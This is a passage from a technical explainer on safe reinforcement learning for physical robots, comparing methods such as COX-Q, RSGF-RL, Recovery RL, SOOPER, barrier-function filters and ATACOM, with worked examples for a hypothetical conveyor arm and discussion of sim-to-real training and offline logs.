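Li and colleagues first tested COX-Q on four simulated robots with a speed limit, training each method ten times. Each step above the limit added 1 to the cost. From midway through training, COX-Q's training cost stayed close to or below the budget on every robot, while each of the other off-policy methods exceeded it on at least one. The finished COX-Q policies had almost no cost. The size of the budget is unclear, because the main text gives 5 per episode of 1,000 steps and the appendix gives 25.

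To separate the effect of exploration from that of the critics, they then trained the same quantile critics with no optimistic shift, with ORAC's shift and with COX-Q's. Most of the improvement in reward came from the critics. Both kinds of shift raised the training cost, but COX-Q's kept it within the budget. Training without a shift is therefore the first option to try for an engineer mainly concerned about damage during training.

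The driving experiment was harder. It covered three scenes: the left turn at an intersection described earlier, a similar turn at a T-junction, and overtaking a slow car on a two-lane highway. The software chose an acceleration and a steering rate every quarter of a second. Colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side incurred a cost of 10 and ended the episode. The table gives results for the T-junction and highway scenes, with 512,000 training steps and 2,000 test episodes each. A timeout means the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds.

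| Method | Overtaking: unsafe events in training | Overtaking: test collisions | Overtaking: test timeouts | T-junction: unsafe events in training | T-junction: test collisions | T-junction: test timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPO-PID (on-policy) | 3,697 | 331 | 0 | 5,513 | 195 | 0 |
| SAC-Lag | 1,570 | 194 | 2 | 1,965 | 55 | 0 |
| CAL | 1,544 | 186 | 1 | 1,675 | 36 | 17 |
| ORAC variant | 3,215 | 97 | 887 | 3,837 | 28 | 86 |
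| COX-Q | 1,665 | 99 | 0 | 1,794 | 21 | 5 |

The comparison between ORAC and COX-Q is the most informative, because Li and colleagues gave both the same type of critic. They wrote their own version of ORAC because its code was unavailable and its original design was unstable on this task. Across the three scenes, COX-Q had 48% to 69% fewer unsafe events than ORAC during training. ORAC's final policy was also too conservative when overtaking, and timed out in 44% of test episodes.

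CAL, which has no optimistic shift, had the fewest unsafe events during training in every scene, ranging from 739 to 1,675. COX-Q had 1,123 to 1,794 but collided less often in testing. In the overtaking scene, COX-Q had 121 more unsafe training events than CAL. If the test rates held, its lower collision rate would offset them after about 2,700 drives. At the intersection, that would take about 77,000 drives. These figures are rough because each comes from a single training run.

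None of the methods came close to meeting the cost limit of 0.01 per episode. Each unsafe event has a cost of 10, so the limit allows one event in 1,000 episodes, or two in the whole test. COX-Q had 103 unsafe events (collisions or departures from the road) when overtaking, 14 at the intersection and 21 at the T-junction. Overtaking was especially hard because the simulator's other cars change lanes instantly and without signalling. During training, COX-Q had roughly one unsafe event for every 70 to 115 seconds of simulated driving.

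The experiment also left out COX-Q's third control, which reduces δ when the predicted cost is over budget. The limit was so low that the predicted cost stayed over budget throughout training, so this control would have switched off the optimistic shift. The experiment therefore tested only the direction and step rules.

Li and colleagues tried several other cost designs before choosing this one. When a collision cost more than leaving the road, the car learned to drive off the road. When an episode continued after an accident, the car might stay off the road until time ran out, filling the replay buffer with useless records. A conveyor arm left leaning on its frame would cause the same problem. Costs based on the predicted time to a collision sped up early learning but led to worse final policies.

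### Why it helped less with obstacle courses

COX-Q's exploration rule made little difference on five navigation tasks. With the same quantile critics, results were similar whether exploration used ORAC's shift, COX-Q's shift or no shift. COX-Q still matched or beat the other off-policy methods on reward, and its training and test costs eventually fell below the limit of 10.

COX-Q's direction rule has an effect only when reward and cost conflict, which rarely happened. In the first 200,000 steps, the rule detected a conflict less than 10% of the time, and less than 2% on a box-pushing task. Li and colleagues note that the obstacles were sparse. Rewards and costs were also rare, so most of the critics' gradients were close to zero and the chosen direction was largely random.

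The step rule also fails when the cost critic is nearly flat because it was trained on too few collisions. COX-Q therefore gives the least protection against hazards the robot has rarely met. In the worked example, the cost rose by 2 per unit of step, and COX-Q shortened the step from 0.8 to 0.5. If the critic instead predicts a rise of only 0.01, the rule permits a step of up to 1/0.01 = 100, so the arm takes the full 0.8. If the true rise is still 2, the cost exceeds the limit by 0.6.

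Adding more critics may not solve this. COX-Q uses disagreement among its critics to detect unfamiliar actions, but it trains them all on one pooled set of predictions. Li and colleagues warn that this could make the critics' estimates too similar for actions far from the data. COX-Q could then fail to detect that those actions are unfamiliar.

For the conveyor arm, COX-Q would be most useful for a cost that the arm meets all the time, such as excessive joint speed.

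### Keeping every update safe

Another approach is to make sure that every policy the robot runs during training meets the cost limit. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, call this *anytime* safety, and their method is RSGF-RL. Let V be a policy's average discounted cost minus the limit, so that V ≤ 0 means safe. In each round, the software runs the current policy for a batch of whole episodes. From these it estimates V and how reward and cost would respond to changes in the policy's parameters. It then picks the parameter change ξ closest to the one that reward alone would favour, subject to

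$$\alpha \hat V + \nabla \hat V^{\top}\xi + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert\xi\rVert^2 \le 0 .$$

A policy well below its cost limit has room for a larger rise in cost. The β term penalises long updates to leave room for estimation errors. Suppose the policy is 0.5 below its limit, α and β are both 1, and cost rises by 2 per unit of change in the direction that increases reward. The largest permitted change is then about 0.24, which would raise cost by about 0.47. The software makes only a fraction of that change in each round.

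If the current policy is safe, or only slightly unsafe, and the batch is large enough, the next policy is safe with a probability the designer chooses. The proof assumes that costs are bounded, the policy varies smoothly with its parameters, and the policy never makes any action too unlikely. The step size must also be small enough for how sharply the cost can change, which an engineer wouldn't know for a real arm. "Safe" means safe on average, so an individual episode can still end in a collision.

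The batch sizes that the guarantee requires are a serious obstacle. Mestres and colleagues' navigation test used episodes of about 50 steps. At that length, with γ = 0.98 and a cost of at most 1 per step, their bound requires about 760,000 fresh episodes per update to estimate the average cost to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Real errors are usually much smaller than this worst-case bound allows. The test used only 100 fresh episodes per round, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, though the results can still show that the method works on that task.

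Reusing old episodes makes the bound far worse. Kim and Oh's off-policy TRC reweights one recorded step at a time, but RSGF-RL reweights the whole episode by multiplying the probability ratios of all its actions. If the new policy is at most 5% more likely than the old one to choose any action, a 50-step episode can get a weight of up to 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11. The number of old episodes needed grows with the square of that weight, to about 130 times the number of fresh ones. With 200 steps the factor is about 300 million, and it would be larger still for the conveyor arm, whose episodes last 1,200 steps.

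RSGF-RL reused very little data in the navigation test, where a simulated robot crossed a floor plan with obstacles. Each update combined 100 new episodes with 100 from the previous policy. This reuse brought no clear benefit until Mestres and colleagues restricted the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2. The method then needed fewer rounds than its on-policy version or CPO, and its policies stayed safe throughout training or recovered from an unsafe start. But restricting the weights biases the estimates, which the proof requires to be unbiased. Training took 1,500 rounds of 100 episodes, which would be about 104 hours of motion at 20 steps a second.

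*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends RSGF-RL to biased estimates and tests it on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. PPO computes each update. If the update satisfies the inequality, the software applies it. Otherwise, the software applies the nearest update that does.

The method was trained entirely on fresh data from 2,048 to 8,192 simulated robots running in parallel, for 520 million to 790 million steps per task. At 50 actions a second, that is four to six months of experience for the humanoid. In simulation, the walking policy violated its limits on height, tilt and balance much less often than plain PPO's policy did, and eventually earned a similar reward. On squatting, RSGF-RL was safer than CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO. The real drone avoided its obstacles and stayed inside the arena, but the paper gives no count of trials or violations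 for either real robot.

The guarantee is also much weaker than the results. Under it, each update multiplies an initial violation by at most 1 − αh, where h is the step size, until the violation reaches a level set by the bias and the sampling error. For the walking task, αh was 0.00001 and there were about 7,900 updates. An untrained humanoid falls over, so training starts with a violation, and only about 8% of it is guaranteed to be gone by the end. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees are loose and that the experiments didn't meet their requirements on batch size and step size.

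So neither the proof nor the hardware tests show that off-policy learning on a real robot can keep every policy safe. The newer theory could in principle apply to a SAC-style cost critic, since it allows for bias. But the permitted violation grows with the bias, and cost critics tend to underestimate cost. SAC also usually updates its policy at every step, which is 72,000 times an hour on the conveyor arm, so there is no time to collect even one episode from each version.

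An engineer could still borrow the idea of checking policies before using them. The arm would explore with a frozen policy for a few hundred episodes while the software trains a copy. The copy would take over only after its measured cost stayed within budget in a slow trial beside the foam frame. That trial should include the random variation and any optimistic shift, because both will affect the arm's actions when it explores. The engineer could also leave the shift at zero until the critic's predictions near the frame match the measured costs.

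## Adding a backup controller or an action filter

A policy that stays within its budget on average can still issue a command that drives the robot's elbow into the frame. The methods described so far change how the policy tends to behave, but they don't stop a bad command before it reaches the motors. Software can do that with a backup controller or an action filter.

A *backup policy* takes over control of the robot from the learning policy. It requires a controller that is already safe and a forecast of when to call it, and it must act early enough to prevent a violation. An *action filter* leaves the learning policy in control but changes its commands, ideally as little as possible. It requires a formula for the safety limit and a model of how each command moves the robot. It checks every command but leaves most of them unchanged.

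Either way, the robot sometimes takes a different action from the one the policy proposed, so the designer also has to decide which action to store in the replay buffer.

### Learning when to hand over

The backup policy and the warning signal can both come from data. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained one policy for the task and a second, the recovery policy, purely to avoid violations. A safety critic chooses between them by predicting the risk of a violation. Its training target is

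$$y = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\bar Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a') .$$

The cost c is 1 at a violation, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. If the discount factor γ_risk were 1, the critic would predict the probability that the episode ends in a violation. If the prediction for the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold, the robot takes the recovery policy's action instead. The software repeats the check at the next step, so the task policy may soon regain control.

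The critic can't predict violations until it has examples of them, so the researchers supplied some before training. Their physical robot was a da Vinci research system, a cable-driven surgical robot with delicate arms. It had to use camera images to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. To collect the examples, the team repeatedly placed the tip at random and steered it towards the nearest obstacle, recording 6,000 steps, 649 of them violations.

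Recovery RL then achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the better of its two competitors, plain SAC and SAC with a Lagrange multiplier. Each method had three training runs. The ratio leaves out the 649 violations collected in advance under supervision, which an engineer adding up the wear on a robot should still include.

Fewer examples may be enough. On a simulated task of pulling one block out of a group, Recovery RL still did well when Thananjeyan and colleagues cut the advance data from 20,000 steps to 1,000. If the proportion of violations stayed the same, those 1,000 steps contained only about 18. With no advance data, performance was much worse.

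On the surgical robot, the safety critic's warning came late or not at all. With the discount γ_risk set to 0.55, a collision certain to happen five steps later would score 0.55⁵, or 0.0503, just over the threshold of 0.05. One six steps later would score only 0.028, so the recovery policy had at most five steps to prevent a collision. None of the robot's recorded violations happened while the recovery policy was in control, which suggests that the safety critic was the weak part. On the simulated block task, by contrast, the recovery policy was already in control for at least 95% of violations but couldn't prevent them. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that where recovery is hard to learn, the same warning could be used to call a human supervisor.

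### Keeping enough budget for the backup

Recovery RL ends an episode at the first violation, so it doesn't keep the running total that a limit such as six unsafe steps per episode requires. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduced SOOPER, which keeps this total and reserves part of the allowed total for the backup policy.

SOOPER starts with a backup policy that is cautious but not very good at the task, which may come from a simulator or from recorded data. Before each action, the software forecasts the cost of taking that action and then letting the backup policy finish the episode. It adds this to the cost so far, and allows the action only if

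$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\,\hat Q_c^{\text{backup}}(s_t,a_t) \;<\; d .$$

Suppose the budget d is 10 and the arm has already used 4, with all costs discounted to the start of the episode. The policy proposes a swing with a forecast cost of 5. The total of 9 is within budget, so the arm makes the swing, which adds no cost. The policy then proposes moving closer to the frame, with a forecast of 7. That would bring the total to 11, so the backup policy takes over until the episode ends. It should still have enough budget, because the previous check assumed the backup would take over after the swing and gave a total of 9.

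The forecast is deliberately pessimistic. Several neural networks learn to predict the robot's next state, and the software adds a penalty to the forecast wherever their predictions disagree. An unfamiliar swing therefore triggers the backup sooner than a familiar one with the same average forecast.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the expected cost stays within d in every training episode. They also prove that the average shortfall in reward relative to the best safe policy shrinks towards zero over many episodes. The proof assumes that random disturbances follow a bell curve, and that motion, reward and cost vary smoothly with the state and action, within known bounds. The true physics must lie within the learned model's error range, and the backup policy must meet the limit under every version of the physics that seems plausible at the start. Even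 then, the guarantee covers only expected cost, as RSGF-RL's does.

The learning policy trains inside the learned model, where a dangerous swing does no damage. A simulated run ends when the backup would take over, and the policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward the backup would have earned from that point. The policy therefore learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can safely earn more itself. When the researchers removed these endings in two simulated tasks, the policy's safety costs stayed high because its training no longer accounted for takeovers.

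SOOPER reuses all its past data through a learned model of the robot, which makes it a model-based method. SAC-Lag and the other model-free off-policy methods instead train their critics directly on recorded steps. The switching rule doesn't depend on how the policy learns. In simulation, Wendl and colleagues combined the rule with another constrained method, CRPO, and the combination also stayed safe but learned more slowly and earned less reward than SOOPER.

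The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, so it was higher at higher speed. The backup policy came from a simulator. Over five training runs, SOOPER finished with about twice the backup policy's reward, and the average measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training. In a second test, the backup policy came from 25,000 steps of recorded driving, and SOOPER again improved on it without exceeding the limit.

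Both tests measured training cost on a real machine, but the obstacles stayed still and motion-capture cameras tracked the car. The results therefore provide little evidence about performance at a site where the robot has to find the hazards itself.

### Slowing down before a wall

An action filter has to turn a limit on position into a limit on each command. Control engineers often use a *control barrier function*, a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, define safety as never leaving the safe set after starting inside it. A barrier filter enforces this by requiring

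$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h ,$$

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left. For a robot x metres from a wall, h is simply x, so the robot may approach at no more than αx. With α = 2 per second, that allows 2 m/s at a distance of 1 m and 0.2 m/s at 10 cm. The filter then picks the permitted command closest to the policy's own.

Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, describe a different approach called ATACOM, which changes the effect of the policy's commands. It adds a *slack variable* μ, equal to the distance left before the limit. The robot can approach the wall only by using up slack, and the slack shrinks ever more slowly as it nears zero. ATACOM works out which combined changes in position and slack respect this rule, and the policy chooses among them. With a single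 joint and a wall, the policy's command u produces a speed of

$$v = u\,\frac{a(\mu)}{\sqrt{1+a(\mu)^2}}, \qquad a(\mu) = e^{\beta\mu}-1 .$$

The setting β determines how early the robot slows down. The table shows the actual speed when the policy's output is 1 m/s, with α = 2 per second and β = 2 per metre.

| Distance to wall | Towards wall, barrier filter | Towards wall, ATACOM | Away from wall, barrier filter | Away from wall, ATACOM |
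|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.99 m/s | 1.00 m/s | 0.99 m/s |
| 10 cm | 0.20 m/s | 0.22 m/s | 1.00 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| 2 cm | 0.04 m/s | 0.04 m/s | 1.00 m/s | 0.04 m/s |

The two methods slow the approach almost equally, but ATACOM also slows the retreat, so a robot near the wall takes a long time to get away. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that fixes this, called ATACOM-DC. It first checks whether a command would reduce the distance to each limit, and ignores the limits that the robot is moving away from. In the table's example, the robot would then retreat at the full 1 m/s.

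Magliano and colleagues tested both versions with SAC in simulation, running each 15 times on two air hockey tasks and one in which a drone had to follow a moving target around an obstacle. ATACOM-DC learned faster on every task, and violations stayed close to zero with either version. On the hardest task, in which a seven-joint arm struck a puck, SAC without ATACOM learned nothing useful. ATACOM-DC's faster shots caused small violations on this task because its model of the arm left out the motor torques and the low-level controller.

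With several joints, motion parallel to a wall uses up no slack, so ATACOM lets the arm slide along the frame at full speed. It doesn't need a backup policy, and the learning policy can explore at random from the first step. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues used it to continue training a policy on a real air-hockey robot. But ATACOM needs a model of how commands move the robot and a smooth formula for every limit. The robot also can't be at more limits at once than it has motors.

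The barrier rule assumes that commands can change continuously, but the conveyor arm holds each one for 0.05 seconds. With α = 2, an arm 10 cm from the wall moves at most 1 cm before the next check. With α = 30, the rule would permit 3 m/s, and at that speed the arm would hit the wall before the next check.

A filter can also stop the robot from doing its job. Kushwaha and Biron list two open problems for strict barrier filters: sometimes no command satisfies every limit, and sometimes the robot gets stuck. An arm reaching for a part in a corner might stop short because every direct move brings it closer to one wall or the other, even though a longer route exists.

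### A filter on an arm and a humanoid

Robots can't change speed instantly, so a filter for a heavy machine has to limit acceleration. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, built one that works with policies that have already finished training. For a robot at distance e from its safety margin, the simplest version of their rule is

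$$\ddot e \;\ge\; -\lambda\,\dot e - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}\,e .$$

Suppose λ is 4 and the arm is 0.5 m from the limit, approaching at 1 m/s. The rule then requires it to brake at 2 m/s² or more. If its motors can brake at only 1 m/s², no command satisfies the rule. The rule also has to be active before the arm picks up speed. If the filter starts when the arm is at the same distance but approaching at 1.5 m/s, the rule requires braking of at least 4 m/s². Braking only as hard as the rule requires from then on would still carry the arm past the limit a second later.

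In each control cycle, the software looks for the joint accelerations that best match the policy's command while staying within limits on joint position, speed and torque and avoiding collisions between parts of the robot. On the humanoid, the whole calculation took about 0.35 milliseconds out of a 2.5-millisecond cycle.

The first robot was a seven-joint Kinova arm whose policy had learned to reach for targets without safety constraints. In normal use, the filter did not measurably change the arm's path. When the researchers started the arm from an unfamiliar pose, the policy alone drove a joint past its limit and the hardware shut itself down. With the filter, the arm had no violations.

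The second was a Unitree H1 humanoid with 19 joints, whose walking policy had been trained under constraints. Muraccioli and colleagues ran two versions of the filter on the real robot for about a minute each. One stays close to the policy's motor torques, and the other to the accelerations those torques would produce.

| Violations per second | Policy alone | Filter matching torque | Filter matching acceleration |
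|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Motor torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The total fell by 92% with the better version, but nearly all of that drop came from torque, which a simple cap in the motor drives could also have limited. Speed violations fell by only a quarter with one version and rose with the other. In simulation, both versions removed every violation. The real robot was over 8 kg heavier than in its official model, and the corrected model was still imperfect. The filter estimates unexplained forces and compensates for them, but the estimate lags when a foot hits the ground.

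The formal guarantee allows for such errors. If the actual acceleration differs from the planned one by at most δ, a joint that starts within its speed limit can exceed it by at most δ/λ. With λ = 10 and an error of at most 2 rad/s², the joint can exceed its limit by at most 0.2 rad/s. An engineer could lower the software's speed limit by that amount if there is a reliable bound on the error.

### What goes into the replay buffer

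Suppose the conveyor arm is 10 cm from the frame, the policy proposes moving towards the frame at 1 m/s, and the filter cuts the speed to 0.2 m/s. The part misses the belt, so the reward is zero, but nothing unsafe happens.

Suppose the policy proposes 1 m/s, but the robot executes 0.2 m/s and receives no reward. If the record stores only the executed speed, the reward critic links the lack of reward to 0.2 m/s and learns nothing about proposing 1 m/s. It may continue to overestimate that action, and the policy may continue to propose it. Recovery RL therefore stores the proposed action for the task policy. When Thananjeyan and colleagues stored the executed action instead, the simulated robot rarely completed the block task. ATACOM also stores the action its policy proposes.

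The safety critic's records, by contrast, need to contain the executed action. A record pairing the proposed 1 m/s with zero cost would train the critic to predict that moving toward the frame at that speed is harmless. Recovery RL uses the critic to determine when to intervene, so such records would gradually stop it from intervening when it should.

Off-policy learning relies on old records staying accurate, but records that store the proposed action can become wrong when the filter changes. The result of a proposed action depends on the filter as well as the arm. If the engineer later raises α from 2 to 4, the same proposal at 10 cm will produce 0.4 m/s, which won't match the old record. Recovery RL has this problem throughout training because its safety critic and recovery policy keep changing.

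The log should therefore contain both the proposed and the executed action, and the filter's settings at the time. If the filter is a formula, the designer could train the reward critic on executed actions and pass each new proposal through the current filter before the critic scores it. Old records would then stay valid, but the policy would get no guidance about any part of a command that the filter removes.

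SOOPER avoids the problem by storing only the actions the robot executed and training its model of the robot on them. The policy learns about takeovers from simulated runs that end early.

A policy trained with a filter may also come to depend on it. If the filter always slows the arm to a very low speed, nothing in training discourages the policy from commanding 1 m/s at 2 cm from the frame. The filter then has to stay on after training, and the engineer should test what happens if it fails.

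The log should include a separate count of interventions. If the filter prevents every violation, the measured cost is zero, and a multiplier based on that cost will fall to zero. The policy may then propose unsafe actions more often without any increase in the measured cost.

### Where the safe controller comes from

All these methods require inputs prepared in advance, and preparing them may be the hard part. SOOPER's proof assumes a backup policy that is already safe on the real robot. ATACOM and barrier filters need a formula for every hazard and a model of the robot. An engineer who had all of these for a cluttered, poorly mapped site might have little need for safe reinforcement learning.

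Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that safe exploration is generally ill-posed without prior knowledge, because nobody can certify any policy as safe. Their own method checks each new policy against many sampled versions of the physics, but it must still start with at least one policy that is safe, with some margin, under every plausible version.

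The backup policy only has to be safe, and a slow, cautious controller is often easy to write. For example, the conveyor arm could lift its gripper straight up at 5 cm/s and wait. This backup would deliver no parts, but the learning policy can do that. In a simulation by Wendl and colleagues, a robot had to find a small goal among hazards. A hand-written backup that only braked kept the robot within its cost limit, but the robot learned more slowly than with SOOPER's trained backup, which could already reach a larger goal.

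A backup controller that is safe when it takes over a stationary arm may not be safe when it takes over during a fast swing. An arm moving at 1 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 cm to stop, so no backup can stop it in time if the handover happens 5 cm from the frame. SOOPER's forecast accounts for the arm's current speed, but it comes from a learned model that may have been trained on few handovers at that speed. The engineer should test handovers beside the foam frame during the fastest swings the arm can make.

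Too much caution can also stop the robot from learning, because the policy never tries a risky swing if the backup takes over every time. Vignola and colleagues criticise existing methods, including SOOPER, for often being too conservative. In SOOPER's own simulated tests, though, the backup took over less often as the model improved.

A filter can also work without an exact constraint formula. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) replaced the hand-written distance formulas in ATACOM with learned ones, so it could handle complicated shapes and work near people. A later version learns the constraint from experience, but its protection then depends on how well it has learned that constraint. Magliano and colleagues found that much of the early risk came from the unprotected practice used to start the learning. A version that skipped this practice and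 learned the constraints directly was safer and faster to train.

The reply to the objection is convincing for the fixed steel frame. It is much less convincing for a part that slips in the gripper, because the forecast that should trigger the backup in that case has to come from the same kind of data as the cost critic.

### When stopping is dangerous

A real robot keeps moving after the command to stop, and some robots are less safe once they have stopped. Many designs nevertheless treat stopping as always safe. Wendl and colleagues criticise one earlier method for assuming an emergency stop that works instantly in any state.

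A walking humanoid is the clearest case because it must keep moving its feet to stay upright. Muraccioli and colleagues simulated their H1 on uneven ground, where the filter sometimes found no command that satisfied every limit. When that happened, one fallback damped the joints, which resists all motion, and the other returned control to the walking policy with only its torque capped. Neither did significantly better, and the typical robot lasted 10 to 11 seconds with or without the filter.

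On flat ground at high speed, the filter removed all joint-limit violations and self-collisions, but every filtered run still ended in a fall. Limits on joints and torques protect the robot's parts, but they don't stop it from falling on a person standing next to it.

Stopping a robot can be dangerous. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and a car that brakes halfway through a left turn stays in the path of oncoming traffic. Even the conveyor arm can stop in the wrong place. If it stops with its gripper just above the belt, the next part will hit it, and if it stops while pressing someone against the frame, it may keep them trapped there.

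The backup policy should therefore aim for a state that the robot can hold indefinitely. The drone should land, and the arm should lift clear of the belt and the frame before applying its brakes. A humanoid might crouch or sit if it has time. The designer has to set the trigger early enough for the robot to finish the whole manoeuvre. The conveyor arm needs four seconds, or 80 decisions, to lift its gripper 20 cm at 5 cm/s, which is far longer than the five steps of warning in the surgical-robot experiment.

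## Starting from simulation, recorded data and human corrections

A backup controller intervenes less often if the learning policy is already competent. SAC normally begins with an untrained network, so its first actions are close to random. The conveyor arm would move erratically beside a steel frame before the cost critic had learned anything. A simulator, old logs or a human operator can each provide a better start.

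Off-policy methods suit a mix of simulation, recorded data and human corrections because each record contains only the state, action, reward, cost and next state. SAC can learn from a record regardless of whether an earlier policy, a hand-written controller or a person chose the action, so one replay buffer can hold simulated steps, old logs, demonstrations and live corrections. PPO can also start from a policy trained in parallel simulation, but it can't reuse the old data in later updates.

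The records need the same kinds of sensor readings and actions and the same time step, so a log of motor torques won't work for a policy that outputs target speeds. The engineer can often fill in missing safety costs. If an old log contains joint angles, software can calculate the arm's clearance from the frame at every step, but it can't recover the force of a contact that no sensor measured.

Simulated steps need more caution than real ones because they record how the simulator behaves, which may differ from how the real arm and frame behave.

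### Why a good policy can get worse

As and colleagues trained SAC in simulation and then continued training on three robots. A Franka Panda arm had to find, grasp and lift a cube using a 64-by-64-pixel greyscale image, a four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow joystick commands, and the race car had to park. All three policies worked in simulation but did worse on the hardware. The arm found the cube but often failed to lift it, and the car overshot its goal. PPO policies also fell well short of what further training achieved, so the problem wasn't specific to SAC. The Go1 had an extra handicap because the researchers limited its speed commands in simulation to leave room for improvement.

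Further training on the real robot can make the policy worse, because the critic still overestimates the value of actions that worked in simulation. For example, if the simulated gripper never drops a part, the first few real slips only slightly lower the critic's estimate for fast swings, so the next policy update still favours them.

As and colleagues analyse this as a race between the critic and the actor. Suppose each critic update leaves a fraction q of the critic's error e, and the actor changes once every M critic updates, with learning rate β. The resulting error in the actor's update is at most proportional to

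$$\beta\, q^{M} e .$$

With q = 0.9, an actor that changes after every critic update learns from a critic with 90% of its original error. If the actor waits for 20 critic updates, 12% of the error is left. A smaller β reduces the harm from the remaining error.

The researchers updated the actor once every 20 critic updates, with a low learning rate of 0.00001. When they instead updated both networks together at the same learning rate, training was unstable and none of the three robots improved.

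They also tested a *warm start*, in which the robot first runs the simulator-trained policy unchanged to put real data in the buffer. This lasted 5,000 steps on the Panda and the Go1 and 1,250 on the car. Without it, the Go1 and the car got noticeably worse when learning began, while the Panda learned well either way. On the conveyor arm, 5,000 steps would take about four minutes and could also serve as the trial run for estimating the policy's violation rate.

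Keeping the simulated data helped too, even without a warm start. At first, half of each batch came from simulation, and that share fell to zero over five episodes. In separate tests, the robots learned faster as the researchers added real data from earlier training runs. After about ten minutes of training, including resets, the Panda succeeded on almost every attempt.

None of these experiments included a cost critic, so a safe version would need some changes. Simulation may be the only source of collisions in the buffer, so phasing out simulated data could leave the cost critic with no collisions to learn from. The engineer could keep the simulated collisions with the frame for longer, because the simulator models the frame's position well. The Lagrange multiplier λ should also carry over from simulation. If it restarts at zero, the first policy updates on the real arm will ignore cost.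 SOOPER keeps the simulator-trained policy unchanged as a backup while a new one learns.

Large pretrained policies can be even easier to damage. Many of them output a short sequence of actions at once, and the critic's errors build up over the sequence. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Optimization with Clipped Objective for Bridging Efficiency and Stability*, warn that ordinary off-policy updates can then destroy what the policy learned from demonstrations and make a robot behave dangerously. Their method, POCO, samples several sequences from the current policy and trains it to imitate them, with weights proportional to

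$$\exp(Q/\eta),$$

where Q is the critic's value for a sequence and η sets how strongly the method favours the best one. If three sequences have values of 1, 2 and 3 and η is 1, their weights are 9%, 24% and 67%. The policy moves towards the best of its own suggestions, so it is less likely to jump to an unfamiliar action that the critic overrates. POCO reached a 96.7% success rate on four real manipulation tasks within 50,000 steps of online training, without human corrections.

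### How many updates per real step

The *update-to-data ratio* is the number of critic updates per step on the robot. As and colleagues made 1,250 updates per episode, which gave a ratio of 5 for the Panda and the car and about 1 for the Go1, whose episodes were longer. Smith and colleagues used a ratio of 20 when they trained the A1 to walk.

A higher ratio of updates to steps lets the robot learn more from each step, so it needs fewer steps. But the critic may fit the quirks of a small set of records. At one update per step, training reused the conveyor arm's early near-collision about 700 times. At 20 updates per step, that rises to about 14,000, and the critic may learn the sensor noise in that record as if it were a property of the frame. Extra updates also let the critic's errors spread further between real steps.

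Total violations depend on the number of steps N and the fraction p that are unsafe. A higher ratio lowers N but may raise p. As and colleagues expected a higher ratio could speed up learning on their robots but kept it fairly low for stability.

Computing time also matters. At 20 steps a second, a ratio of 20 updates per step requires 400 updates a second. As and colleagues avoided this by updating the networks between episodes, so the policy stayed fixed while the robot was moving.

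### What logs leave out

A log from human operators lets training start without moving the robot. However, the critic's target includes a predicted value for a′, the action the *new* policy would take next. The log may contain nothing like that action, but the network will still output a value for it. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the resulting mistake *extrapolation error*. A robot that was still practising would soon try the action, and the result would correct the estimate. With a fixed log, the estimate stays uncorrected, and the actor favours whichever actions the critic overrates most.

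That paper's solution, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), keeps the policy close to the actions in the log. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested several methods on Atari games, using data from a single policy. The existing algorithms did worse than the policy that produced the data, and a version of BCQ did better than all of those algorithms.

The cost critic also has trouble learning from logs with few accidents. Suppose careful operators run the conveyor arm for 100 hours, and the arm touches the frame about once per eight-hour shift. The log holds 7.2 million steps but only about 12 contacts, so nearly every training batch will contain none.

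The log also has no fast swings close to the frame, because careful operators don't make them. In the log, faster swings deliver more parts and almost never incur a cost. If both critics extend those trends, the reward critic will overrate a very fast swing and the cost critic will underrate its danger, so both errors push the arm towards the frame. Another 100 hours of careful operation would add very little information about such swings. The surgical-robot team in the previous section learned more about collisions by deliberately causing 649 of them in 6,000 steps.

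One answer is to assume the worst about unfamiliar actions. Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, first label each recorded step with the largest discounted cost over the next H steps:

$$F(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{0\le t<H}\gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

With γ = 0.99, a step half a second (10 steps) before a contact gets a label of 0.90, so the labels also mark the movements that led to each contact. A second network then generates extra actions, and a classifier picks out those that look unsafe or unlike the actions in the log. The method trains the critics to predict a higher cost and a lower reward for these actions. It did particularly well on safety in DSRL, a benchmark for learning safely from recorded data.

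Twelve contacts would still give only twelve examples of how a contact begins. Pessimism would also keep the arm close to what the operators did, so the arm would probably not work much faster than they did. That is acceptable for a starting policy, which can improve later through practice.

### Demonstrations and live corrections

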